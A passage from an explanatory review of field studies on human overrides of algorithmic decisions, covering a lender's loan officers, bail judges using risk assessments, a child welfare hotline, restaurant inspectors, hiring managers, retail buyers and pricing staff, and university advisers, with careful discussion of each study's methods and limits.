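| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 |
| Customer officer works in a remote region | −0.60 |
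| Officer is behind the usual number of approvals that day | −0.70 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer approves the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 |
| Officer approves the loan around a public holiday | −0.39 |

The first five conditions measure soft information, mostly from the comments officers wrote to justify their decisions. One officer noted that a borrower with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. Another wrote that a borrower's debts had grown because of a renovation, since finished. Like the hospital letter, these comments explain a fact that would otherwise count against the applicant.

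Such explanations were also the most reliable of the five measures and stayed at least marginally significant in all of the researchers' checks. Long comments, business prospects and family support had no clear effect once they assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount under either credit limit, as long as the AI's limit covered it. Much of the apparent benefit of soft information may therefore come from lending more to people who went on to repay.

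The evidence of agency problems is somewhat firmer. The lender displays each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room, and the number of approvals affects bonuses. Officers who had fallen behind made less profitable decisions, and this result held in every check. An officer might also fall behind because she has a run of difficult cases, so pressure may not be the whole explanation. The effect of a shared home province disappeared in a check that used the AI's estimated profit to predict the officers' profit instead of subtracting one from the other. The result for remote regions held, but it could reflect a lack of information as much as a conflict of interest. Loan officers have to judge how reliable the customer officers are, which is harder when they rarely visit them.

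The evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker than the size of the estimate suggests. Officers did worst with borrowers who had loans elsewhere. In December, the researchers treated such loans as a sign of a complex application that strained the officer's attention. In April, they treated them as a sign of algorithm aversion, reasoning that the AI has an advantage in these cases and officers should defer to it. The estimate hardly changed (from −1.39 to −1.47), and it fits either explanation. Their other measure of aversion, requests for documents the AI had already processed, was no longer significant when they tested all the conditions together. Such requests might also have causes other than aversion, such as a bank statement that looks wrong.

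Fatigue seems to matter less. Contributions were slightly lower around public holidays and at 10–11am and 4–5pm, when officers approved the most loans. Together, all the conditions and the controls for month, industry and officer explained only about 3% of the variation between loans. A manager could use the conditions to plan workloads or keep officers away from borrowers they might favour, but not to predict which override will lose money.

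### Changing how the lender evaluates officers

On 1 July 2024, the lender began evaluating officers with equal weight on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans from the previous 12 months. Until then, it had considered loan quality less explicitly. Counting approvals offsets the incentive to refuse good applicants that comes from judging officers on defaults.

Soft information became more useful in the second half of the year. The gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 percentage points, and that associated with business prospects rose from almost nothing to 0.47. Favouritism seems to have fallen, since the loss associated with a shared home province shrank from 1.57 to 0.31 percentage points.

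But the loss from being behind on approvals grew from 0.60 to 0.94 points, which is unsurprising because approvals still made up half of the evaluation. The loss at peak hours rose from zero to 0.60. The researchers' explanation is that judging loan quality takes more concentration, so tired officers make more mistakes when quality counts.

The lender changed the policy for all officers at once, so anything else that changed in the middle of 2024 could have contributed. The sample also changed, because the researchers excluded 6,791 loans that had not yet matured, probably mostly from the second half of the year. The later loans that remained were more likely to be short or paid off early.

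Lenders can also reduce favouritism by changing what the algorithm gives the officer. In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues compared credit scores that only advised officers with algorithmic lending decisions that officers could adjust. The scores had no visible effect on officers' bias against borrowers from outside the area. The algorithmic decisions substantially narrowed the gap between local and nonlocal borrowers in how much they could borrow against their collateral, without widening differences in default. Officers adjusted those decisions only modestly.

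A ready-made decision doesn't always have this effect. The Zhejiang officers also received a complete recommendation, but they changed it drastically. Their lender wanted more approvals than its AI produced, and that goal may have mattered more than the format of the recommendation.

### Verification at LendingClub

The Zhejiang officers could learn things in an interview that the AI didn't have in its data. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that human reviewers can improve on a model while using the same information.

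A study of LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2020 compared borrowers who had identical recorded credit profiles but differed in whether LendingClub had verified their applications. The verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, and the extra interest predicted default beyond what the model's own rate predicted.

A higher rate can also cause default by making the loan harder to repay. To separate the two explanations, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding, which they reasoned had changed interest rates independently of any one borrower's risk. They conclude that the extra interest mainly reflected risk the borrowers already posed. They also say reviewers may have raised rates out of caution, because they feared blame or were unsure about the AI.

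All of this depends on how LendingClub chose which borrowers to verify. Woo and colleagues say that it picked some at random, even when they needed no further review. LendingClub writes in *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* that it runs random checks "at times" for testing, and that its models otherwise use hundreds of data points to flag applications that need confirmation. It had verified income or its source for 69.6% of the loans it had issued since 2008, far more than one would expect from occasional tests.

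Matching borrowers on their credit profiles solves this only if the profiles include whatever caused the flag. Suppose two applicants have the same credit score, income and debts, but one changed his stated income twice while filling in the form. Because of those changes, the model flags him for verification and charges him more. If he later defaults, he appears in the data as a verified borrower with a higher rate and a default, even though no reviewer changed anything.

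The reviewers also probably had information that the model lacked. LendingClub may ask applicants for payslips, annual wage statements or tax records. Its chief technology officer told FinAi News that manual checks of incomes or addresses used to take more than 24 hours, and that AI now does a growing share of them. A reviewer who sees a payslip showing a lower income than the applicant claimed has learned a new fact. If verification helped in this way, the result supports letting reviewers check documents, but not letting them reweigh facts the model has already used.

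### How officers process hard information

In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020), Liu, who later criticised the Zhejiang study, tested how well loan officers weigh hard information, meaning coded demographic and accounting data. He used records from a small-business lender that included all the hard information its officers had, and divided their decisions into a part that this information explained and a part driven by soft information. A machine-learning model processed the hard information substantially better than the officers did.

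According to the summary of his work in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, officers used fewer facts than the model, gave too much weight to the ones that stood out, and tended to combine facts linearly. For example, an officer might add the same amount of risk for every missed payment, although the first may be far more informative than the fifth.

This makes it less likely, though still possible, that reviewers at LendingClub beat the model by reading the same facts better. Someone who is less accurate overall can still notice a risk that a model underrates, and a small correction for that risk could improve predictions of default. But Liu's results make it hard to justify letting officers replace the model's weighting of hard facts with their own.

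His evidence on soft information is less direct, because he measured it as whatever the hard information couldn't explain. That remainder could also include carelessness or a bad mood. Discussing the Zhejiang study, he praised the researchers for reading officers' comments instead, so they could see what kinds of soft information went with better decisions.

### What loan records and experiments can each measure

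Loan records cover ordinary work over a long period, so the Zhejiang researchers could see how decisions changed with the time of day, the number of approvals and the way the lender evaluated officers. By contrast, Dell'Acqua's recruiters made 32 decisions in his main task, and Costello and colleagues followed suppliers' customers for two months after the slider appeared.

Large samples also reveal rare losses. If an officer gains 1% on 95 loans and loses 25% on the other five, her average contribution is −0.3%, even though most of her decisions were improvements. An experiment with a few dozen decisions per person could easily miss the large losses.

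The Zhejiang records don't include any borrower who received the AI's terms and can be fairly compared with one who received the officer's. The years when AI decided alone don't provide a fair comparison either, because regulators limited interest rates between the two periods and the lender later set out to reach borrowers it had been rejecting. Either change could explain a difference in profit between the periods.

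The lender could get a better answer by randomly giving some borrowers the AI's terms and others the officer's. It could start with applicants whom both would approve, to avoid making loans that either would reject. The default rates in the two groups would then show whether larger and longer loans cause defaults, which is what Liu wanted to know. To learn about the applicants that officers refuse, the lender would also have to lend to a few of them at random and accept some losses. The average loan on officers' terms runs for about two years, so the lender might have replaced its model before the results arrived.

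## Bail judges who may override a risk assessment

American bail courts have the same selective labels problem as lenders. If a judge detains a defendant until his trial, nobody finds out whether he would have returned to court. But many courts assign cases to judges in rotation, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this similarity to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. This let them compare the decisions of judges who may override a risk assessment with those the assessment would produce alone.

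In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. For each defendant, the judges saw two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They had full authority to override the recommendation and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

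The judges also had information that the algorithm did not use. The report on each defendant described the charges in detail, gave an address, and sometimes included a pretrial officer's warning, for example that the defendant posed a threat to a witness. But the judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn more by talking to the defendant.

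### A judge who releases 70 of 100 defendants

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and ten of the 70 commit misconduct, a rate of 14%. A colleague with a rate of 12% isn't necessarily better at judging risk, because he may release only 40 defendants, all of them obviously safe. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. They estimate what would have happened if the court had released the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores:

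$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the defendants judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate among the same number of defendants with the lowest scores. If $\Delta_j$ is positive, the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate. If she agrees with the algorithm's ranking of defendants and overrides it only to release fewer of them, $\Delta_j$ is zero.

The algorithm in this city recommended releasing about 84% of defendants. This comparison isn't quite the algorithm-alone benchmark, because it measures a judge who releases 70% against a stricter version of the algorithm than the one whose recommendations she saw.

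The judge's 70 defendants and the algorithm's 70 are different groups. Suppose she released 58 of the algorithm's 70 and detained the other 12. The records show how the 58 behaved, but they would be a misleading sample of all 70 if she detained the 12 for a good reason that wasn't in the algorithm's data.

Other judges' decisions help to fill this gap. Judges on the same shift get cases almost at random, so the lowest-scoring 70% of defendants should be much the same for all of them. If one judge released everyone in that group, the group's misconduct rate under that judge would be the missing number. If nobody did, Angelova and colleagues estimate it by extending the trend across judges. For example, if the misconduct rate was 8% for judges who released 80% of the group and 9% for those who released 90%, the trend reaches 10% when everyone is released. At that rate, seven of the 70 defendants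 would commit misconduct, three fewer than the first judge's ten, so her overrides raised the misconduct rate by about four percentage points.

Angelova and colleagues repeat the calculation at many score cut-offs to cover every judge's release rate, then adjust for chance, since some judges decided few cases. Extending the trend requires little guesswork at most cut-offs, because many judges released nearly all of the low-scoring defendants. Random assignment is essential because, without it, the researchers could only have assumed either that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct or that all of them would. Under those two extremes, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

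### Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm

In the journal version, Angelova and colleagues report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, while the other 10% did better. They also report that most judges made overrides no better than random. The working paper reports that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%.

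Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random release. The margin of error runs from about 42% to 97%, so it is likely but not certain that most judges did worse. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer. When they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and made best- and worst-case assumptions about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

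A judge does worse than random if the defendants she detains would have been safer than the ones she releases. Across the city, judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those released, or about 13 people, committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that if all 100 had been released, 14.7 would have committed misconduct. By a rough calculation, only about 9% of the 17 detained defendants would have done so, but a small error in the 14.7 estimate would change this rate a lot. If the true number were 16.7, which is at the edge of the margin of error, the rate among detained defendants would be about 21%, and detaining them would look more sensible.

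Angelova and colleagues also estimated the monetary cost of the judges' discretion. Using the algorithm to release the same number of people would prevent about 300 offences a year and save society about $2.8 million, based on low estimates of the cost of each crime. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and gain about $58 million in earnings and government benefits, though it would also lead to somewhat more offences in total. On these figures, how many people the court releases matters much more than whether a judge or the algorithm chooses them. The 2.4-point result doesn't reflect this because the method deliberately holds each judge's release rate fixed.

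### What separated the judges

The differences between judges were large and fairly stable. Misconduct rates were 6.6 percentage points higher for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. Angelova and colleagues also split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whom the earlier cases predicted to be one point worse than the algorithm was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later ones, a pattern that luck alone wouldn't produce.

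To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. They counted a judge as "high-skill" if the judge had more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm, which is a generous threshold. As a group, the high-skill judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill judges raised it by 3.5. Some of the gap may be luck, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results they then compared.

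The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was on probation or parole than another defendant with the same score. A court that monitored only how often judges overrode the algorithm, or for which kinds of defendants, couldn't have told the groups apart.

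Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the algorithm used. This model shows how the judges would have decided had they stuck to their usual pattern. The two groups' usual patterns were almost identical, and both were slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their pattern, which suggests that they departed from it for good reasons, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a similar result from Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018, in which a model trained to imitate bail judges would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

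Some of the low-skill judges' mistakes involved private information in the pretrial report. They were less likely than high-skill judges to release defendants who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release defendants who faced a charge of violence against an adult or whose report listed an aggravating factor, although both predict misconduct. But predictable habits, including these and how the judges weighed the algorithm's own inputs, explain only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which low-skill judges raised misconduct. Angelova and colleagues attribute much of the rest to inconsistency.

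Judges were inconsistent partly because they reacted to unrelated cases. Occasionally a judge handled the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, and then recovered. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants didn't detectably change, so the judges don't seem to have become better at spotting risk.

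Low-skill judges accounted for the drop. Their figure fell by 5.6 points, while the figure for high-skill judges rose by 0.2. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the difference between them could be due to chance ($p\approx0.06$ by a rough calculation).

Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they set money bail. High-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, and less to race. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree didn't predict skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested several characteristics, so a difference in one of them could easily have appeared by chance.

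Some of what looks like better prediction by the high-skill judges may instead be the effect of the release conditions they set, as with the suppliers' credit terms in the slider experiment. High-skill judges were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision for people they released and 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar conditions, whereas low-skill judges relied more on money bail. The method assumes that a defendant will behave the same way no matter who releases him. But if supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she releases the same people as other judges.

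### Judges with other goals

Suppose a judge releases a high-risk father because his children have nobody else to look after them. If he then misses a court date, his absence lowers the method's estimate of her skill, even if she predicted his risk perfectly and decided that his children mattered more. Angelova and colleagues therefore have to assume that the judges pursue only the goal the law allows, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low.

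The researchers tested whether judges seemed to do worse than the algorithm only because they had different priorities. Some judges might care mainly about violent crime and not much about missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct separately, and again with each offence weighted by its cost to society. With the cost weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. Other judges might be more lenient with certain groups, so the researchers also looked separately at defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charge severity. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

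A preference for treating white and non-white defendants more equally, even at some loss of accuracy, doesn't explain why many judges did badly. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and these tended to be the more accurate judges.

These tests make it unlikely that the low-skill judges were simply favouring a group that the court records identify. They can't rule out exceptions made for reasons that no record contains, like the father's childcare. The law doesn't permit such exceptions, so a judge who makes them still falls short of her legal task. But teaching her to predict better wouldn't change her decisions.

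Angelova and colleagues suggest using their method in lending, where a similar problem could arise. It would work best at a lender that assigns applications to officers at random and wants only repayment. The Zhejiang lender also wanted its officers to approve more loans, so an officer there who accepted extra risk may have been doing what the lender wanted.

### A recommendation that takes some of the blame

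Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence from Kentucky that fits McLaughlin and Spiess's theory of recommendations and blame.

Bail judges there already had an algorithm's rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The ratings did not change. If recommendations influence judges only by informing them about risk, this one should have had no effect.

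Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which received no such recommendation, before and after the change. Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases. Among cases near the line between moderate and high risk, the increase was about 40%.

But the new policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some may have ignored until then. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. She did this by comparing how sharply decisions changed, before and after the policy, at the line between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation doesn't. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation itself had increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

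She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had none of the algorithm's risk factors. The rate of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points, even though a judge hardly needs an algorithm to see that these defendants are low-risk.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability. Before the change, a judge who released a moderate-risk defendant without money bail would have taken all the blame if the defendant committed a violent crime. Afterwards, whoever designed the recommendation would have shared the blame. This fits the results, but so do other explanations. Kentucky's judges may instead have followed the recommendation because it showed them how much risk the state was willing to accept, or because it was an easy default that saved time.

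Elections provide a different test, because they make a judge's mistakes more damaging to her without changing the algorithm's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Fear of blame would explain the change, since an opponent can easily attack a judge for releasing someone against the algorithm's advice, but so would a wish to look tough on crime.

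Misconduct changed little with the additional detentions, but any benefit would have been hard to detect. Only 17 of the 55 judges in the study faced re-election, according to Angelova and colleagues, and the algorithm recommended detention in just 20% of cases. If judges detained an extra tenth of the defendants recommended for detention, and 30% of them would otherwise have committed misconduct, total misconduct would fall by only 0.6 cases per 100 defendants. Still, there is no sign that public scrutiny made the judges better at choosing which recommendations to override.

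### Comparing judge, algorithm and both together

Researchers could analyse the randomised trial in Dane County without comparing judges with one another. Imai and colleagues published the first analysis of the trial's data in 2023. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, including Imai, compares the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone.

The algorithm was the Public Safety Assessment, which several American jurisdictions use. It takes a defendant's age and criminal history and scores the risk that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release without a deposit.

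The judge was about as accurate with the recommendation as without it. Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, since the algorithm never decided a case. But only their disagreements matter, because when the two agree, they are both right or both wrong. The table covers the 943 cases that the judge decided without seeing the recommendation.

| | Algorithm recommends release | Algorithm recommends cash bail |
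|---|---|---|
| Judge releases without a deposit | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In 195 cases, the algorithm recommended bail but the judge released the defendant without it, so the records show which of them was right. The records don't show this for the 89 cases where only the judge favored bail.

Suppose 39 of the 195 released defendants committed misconduct. The algorithm was then right about those 39 and the judge about the other 156, which puts the judge ahead by 117. The outcomes of the other 89 disagreements are missing, but even if the judge was wrong in all of them, the judge would still be ahead by 28.

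In the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues similarly found that the algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes than the judge did with or without its help. They tested a large language model as another possible replacement for the judge, and it also did worse.

Whether the judge does better than the algorithm also depends on how serious each kind of error is. If releasing someone who commits misconduct is more than four times as bad as setting unnecessary bail, the algorithm does better on the 195 cases in the example.

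In Dane County the judge did better than the algorithm, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm there. The difference could come from the judges or the algorithms, but some of it probably comes from how each study compared them. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of these cases, and the judge set it in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations unchanged, so recommending bail more often counted against the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues would have adjusted its cut-off until it also recommended bail in 25% of cases, then checked whether it had picked the right people. An algorithm that ranks defendants well but recommends bail for too many of them could fail the first test and pass the second. The court could then change the cut-off instead of relying on the judge to correct the recommendations case by case.

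### How far the court evidence agrees

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that studies comparing judges with algorithms have mixed results. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges they studied released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. However, the researchers built that model themselves, whereas most tools that courts use are simple scoring systems. Pretrial tools are only moderately good at telling higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones, with accuracy scores from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

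The review finds more agreement that judges often override algorithms and that the algorithms have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An analysis of 22 observational studies found that risk assessment tools were associated with small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The Dane County trial is much stronger evidence. In that trial, the recommendation changed the judge's decisions by less than six percentage points.

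The effects Albright found seem larger than "modest". One possible reason is that many studies measure the combined effect of introducing a score and a recommendation, averaged over every kind of case. In Kentucky, the recommendation favoured leniency in every affected case, so its effects couldn't cancel out. A recommendation can also have a large effect near a cut-off and very little effect elsewhere. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain, although the risk score shown to the judge changed at the same point.

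Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no evidence that judges rely too much on algorithms. They cite Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the influence of a sentencing algorithm in Virginia decreased over time. This decrease is some reassurance against automation bias. A judge who often overrides an algorithm may still accept its other recommendations without checking them, so frequent overrides alone are not reassuring.

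## Overrides in public services, hiring, retail and investment advice

Errors with a known cause make it easier to tell whether reviewers check an algorithm's output. A software fault at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed workers some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores as readily as right ones.

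### A faulty score at a child welfare hotline

Hotline workers take calls alleging child abuse or neglect and decide whether to order an investigation. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 that reflected the chance that a child in the case would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If any child's score for removal reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

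The fault made some live database queries return zeros when the true values were higher. The model could therefore score a family with a long history in the child welfare system as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated all the scores from the correct data and compared the two sets.

Workers ordered an investigation in 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but in only 57% of those where the label was a mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. When a case should have had the mandatory label, the displayed score made almost no difference to how often they investigated, even if it was more than 12 points too low. But except at the top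 of the scale, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases for which the same score was correct.

The workers had heard the call, which the model didn't use. They could also open the county's administrative records, which showed the correct facts even when the model had received zeros. They had learned to read those records before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after a score is in place would do as well.

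Workers may not have noticed the errors, since someone who decided from the call and the records and barely glanced at the score would produce much the same pattern. But workers didn't ignore the score altogether. Once the tool was in use, the investigation rate for cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

An "error" in this study is a difference from the model's corrected score, so it doesn't show what was best for the child. Outcomes provide some evidence of that, but only for families who were investigated. Among those in the 11 to 15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

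Missing data are also easier for a reviewer to catch than most errors. Workers had information that the model lacked only because of the fault, and they lost this advantage once the county fixed it. The study is good evidence for letting reviewers see the original records, but weaker evidence on whether they can predict better than a model that reads the same records correctly.

Human review may also have affected fairness at this hotline, depending on the comparison. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues later compared the workers with the algorithm alone. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of that study, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9%.

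### Inspectors who preferred their own lists

Restaurant inspectors also know things about their area that a model doesn't, but in one American city this didn't help them. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a pilot there, and a draft of it (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) gives detailed figures.

The city wanted every restaurant inspected at least twice a year, but its 20 to 30 inspectors reached only 40% of that target. For eight weeks in early 2016, inspectors listed the restaurants they planned to visit. The city then added restaurants selected by two algorithms and shuffled the list. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations. The other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors were supposed to work down the list. They knew that the city's data team had added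 restaurants, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

Inspectors found an average of 6.8 violation points at restaurants that only they had ranked highly, with 1 point for a minor problem and 5 for a serious one. They found about 5 points more at restaurants that an algorithm had ranked highly, and the simple average did nearly as well as the machine-learning model. Yet inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had picked and fewer than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had picked.

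They had time to visit only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists. But because the order was random, working down the list would have cut both kinds about equally.

The reason inspectors gave most often for their overrides was that the lists ignored travel distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors often passed up a closer restaurant that an algorithm had picked. Inspectors also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue, popular or especially hazardous restaurants. In the published version, Kim and colleagues accept that overrides were partly attempts to serve other goals, but they still found no improvement in outcomes.

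The inspectors seem to have relied on rules of thumb. They thought older businesses, seafood restaurants and chains were more likely to have violations, and the restaurants they ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' picks. Their work gave them little chance to find out that a rule of thumb was poor, because an inspector who visits old restaurants will find violations there but never learn what he would have found at the newer ones he skipped.

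The researchers don't know how clean the unvisited restaurants were either. If inspectors visited only the worst-looking of the algorithms' suggestions, the 5-point gap is an overestimate. This is less likely because the algorithms didn't rank the visited restaurants noticeably higher than the inspectors did. Past violations may also partly reflect how strict the previous inspector was.

Managers elsewhere still valued inspectors' judgment. Glaeser and colleagues interviewed 29 inspection departments for the draft, and all of them let inspectors set their own priorities. One manager pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches. This is private information that a model trained on yearly averages would miss. But giving inspectors full authority because of a few such cases also gives them authority over all the other cases.

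### Exceptions to a hiring test

A manager who meets job applicants may similarly know things about them that a test doesn't measure. Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw only written applications, so the experiment couldn't show whether this is true. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied employers who used a job test and found that managers who made more exceptions to its ranking hired workers who left sooner.

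It makes sense to compare managers instead of judging each exception separately. If a manager hires the applicant ranked fifth over the one ranked second, and the new worker leaves after three months, we can't tell whether the exception was a mistake, because the other applicant might have left after two. But if exceptions drew on good private information, then across many hires, managers who made more of them should have had workers who stayed longer, provided the managers were choosing from similar applicants.

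That proviso matters because a manager in a town with plenty of other jobs may lose the best-ranked applicants to rival employers, so hiring the next applicant can look like an exception. Glaeser and colleagues word the finding carefully for this kind of reason, describing managers who "appear to hire against job test scores". Employers also want more than long stays, and the shorter stays would matter less if these workers did better work while they were there.

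Subject to those limits, the result is consistent with the inspection pilot. In both settings, reviewers had information that the algorithm lacked, but those who more often used it as a reason to depart from the algorithm's ranking did not get better results.

### New car parts and old ones

A retailer of replacement car parts tested its employees' overrides more directly, by carrying out some and ignoring others.

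*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month experiment at a car parts retailer. The retailer's algorithm forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flagged poor sellers for removal to free up shelf space. The buyers, who decide what the stores stock, rejected its choices more than half the time and kept the flagged parts. In the experiment, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

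This design avoids much of the selective labels problem because the retailer keeps the same part in one store, removes it from another, and sees the profit in both. A lender could do the same by randomly ignoring some of its loan officers' overrides.

*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) reports that the overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The losses came from products with steady or falling sales, which made up the vast majority of the more than 30,000 parts.

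Even without the exact mix of products, it is clear that such an average can hide large differences between them. If new parts had brought in a tenth of the profit, overrides on those parts would have raised total profit by 2.3%, while overrides on everything else would have cut the profit on those other products by about 9%. The retailer could have kept the gain and avoided the loss by accepting overrides only for new parts.

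The buyers did better with new parts because they had information that the algorithm lacked. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer gets parts from the manufacturer. An independent retailer sees few of those sales, so its algorithm has almost no history to learn from. The manufacturer knows which parts are already failing, and the researchers learned in interviews that its staff talk to the buyers all the time. For a part that has been on sale for ten years, the sales record already contains most of what a supplier could tell the buyers.

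This is the clearest evidence in any of these settings that private information explains when overrides help, because the same buyers, with the same skill and employer, helped with one kind of product and did harm with another. The explanation is still partly a theory, since the experiment randomised the overrides but not the conversations with suppliers. New parts could also differ in other ways. For example, an algorithm with no sales history may make worse forecasts, which leaves more errors for anyone to correct.

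At Zalando, a large European online retailer, algorithms set most prices and employees can override them. In *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report two experiments, covering over 700,000 products in total, that varied whether the employees' overrides took effect. The first, with 32,000 products in 12 countries, focused on overrides that were likely to do badly according to a profit forecast. It therefore tested whether a company can identify bad overrides in advance, which is more useful to know than the average effect if the company plans to keep some overrides. One weakness the researchers noticed was that employees often set the same price in every market.

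### Advisers who choose what help to offer

An algorithm that only raises an alert leaves more to human judgment than one that recommends a price. At Georgia State University, software estimated which students were at academic risk, but an adviser had to find out what was wrong and decide what to do.

At Georgia State, a randomised trial put 520 first-year students in an intensive programme with alerts, regular reviews of their degree plans and specially trained advisers. Another 517 had ordinary advising. After four years, the first group's average grade was 0.16 points higher, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. The trial covered eleven institutions, and only Georgia State had significant gains.

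Those results are for the whole programme, so they don't show how much was due to the advisers' judgment and how much to the software. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, tried to separate the two using the advisers' records of 5,269 meetings. After each meeting, the adviser had ticked what she did on a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling.

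An adviser may send only one of two students to career counselling even though both have the same school grades, test scores and family finances. If she chose using only these data, her choice shouldn't predict which student later does better, unless the counselling itself makes a difference. Schechtman and colleagues looked for interventions that did predict later grades or whether students stayed enrolled, after accounting for the data an algorithm could have used, and found five. On that basis, they estimate that about two in three interventions were "plausibly" aimed at the right students with the help of information an algorithm lacked.

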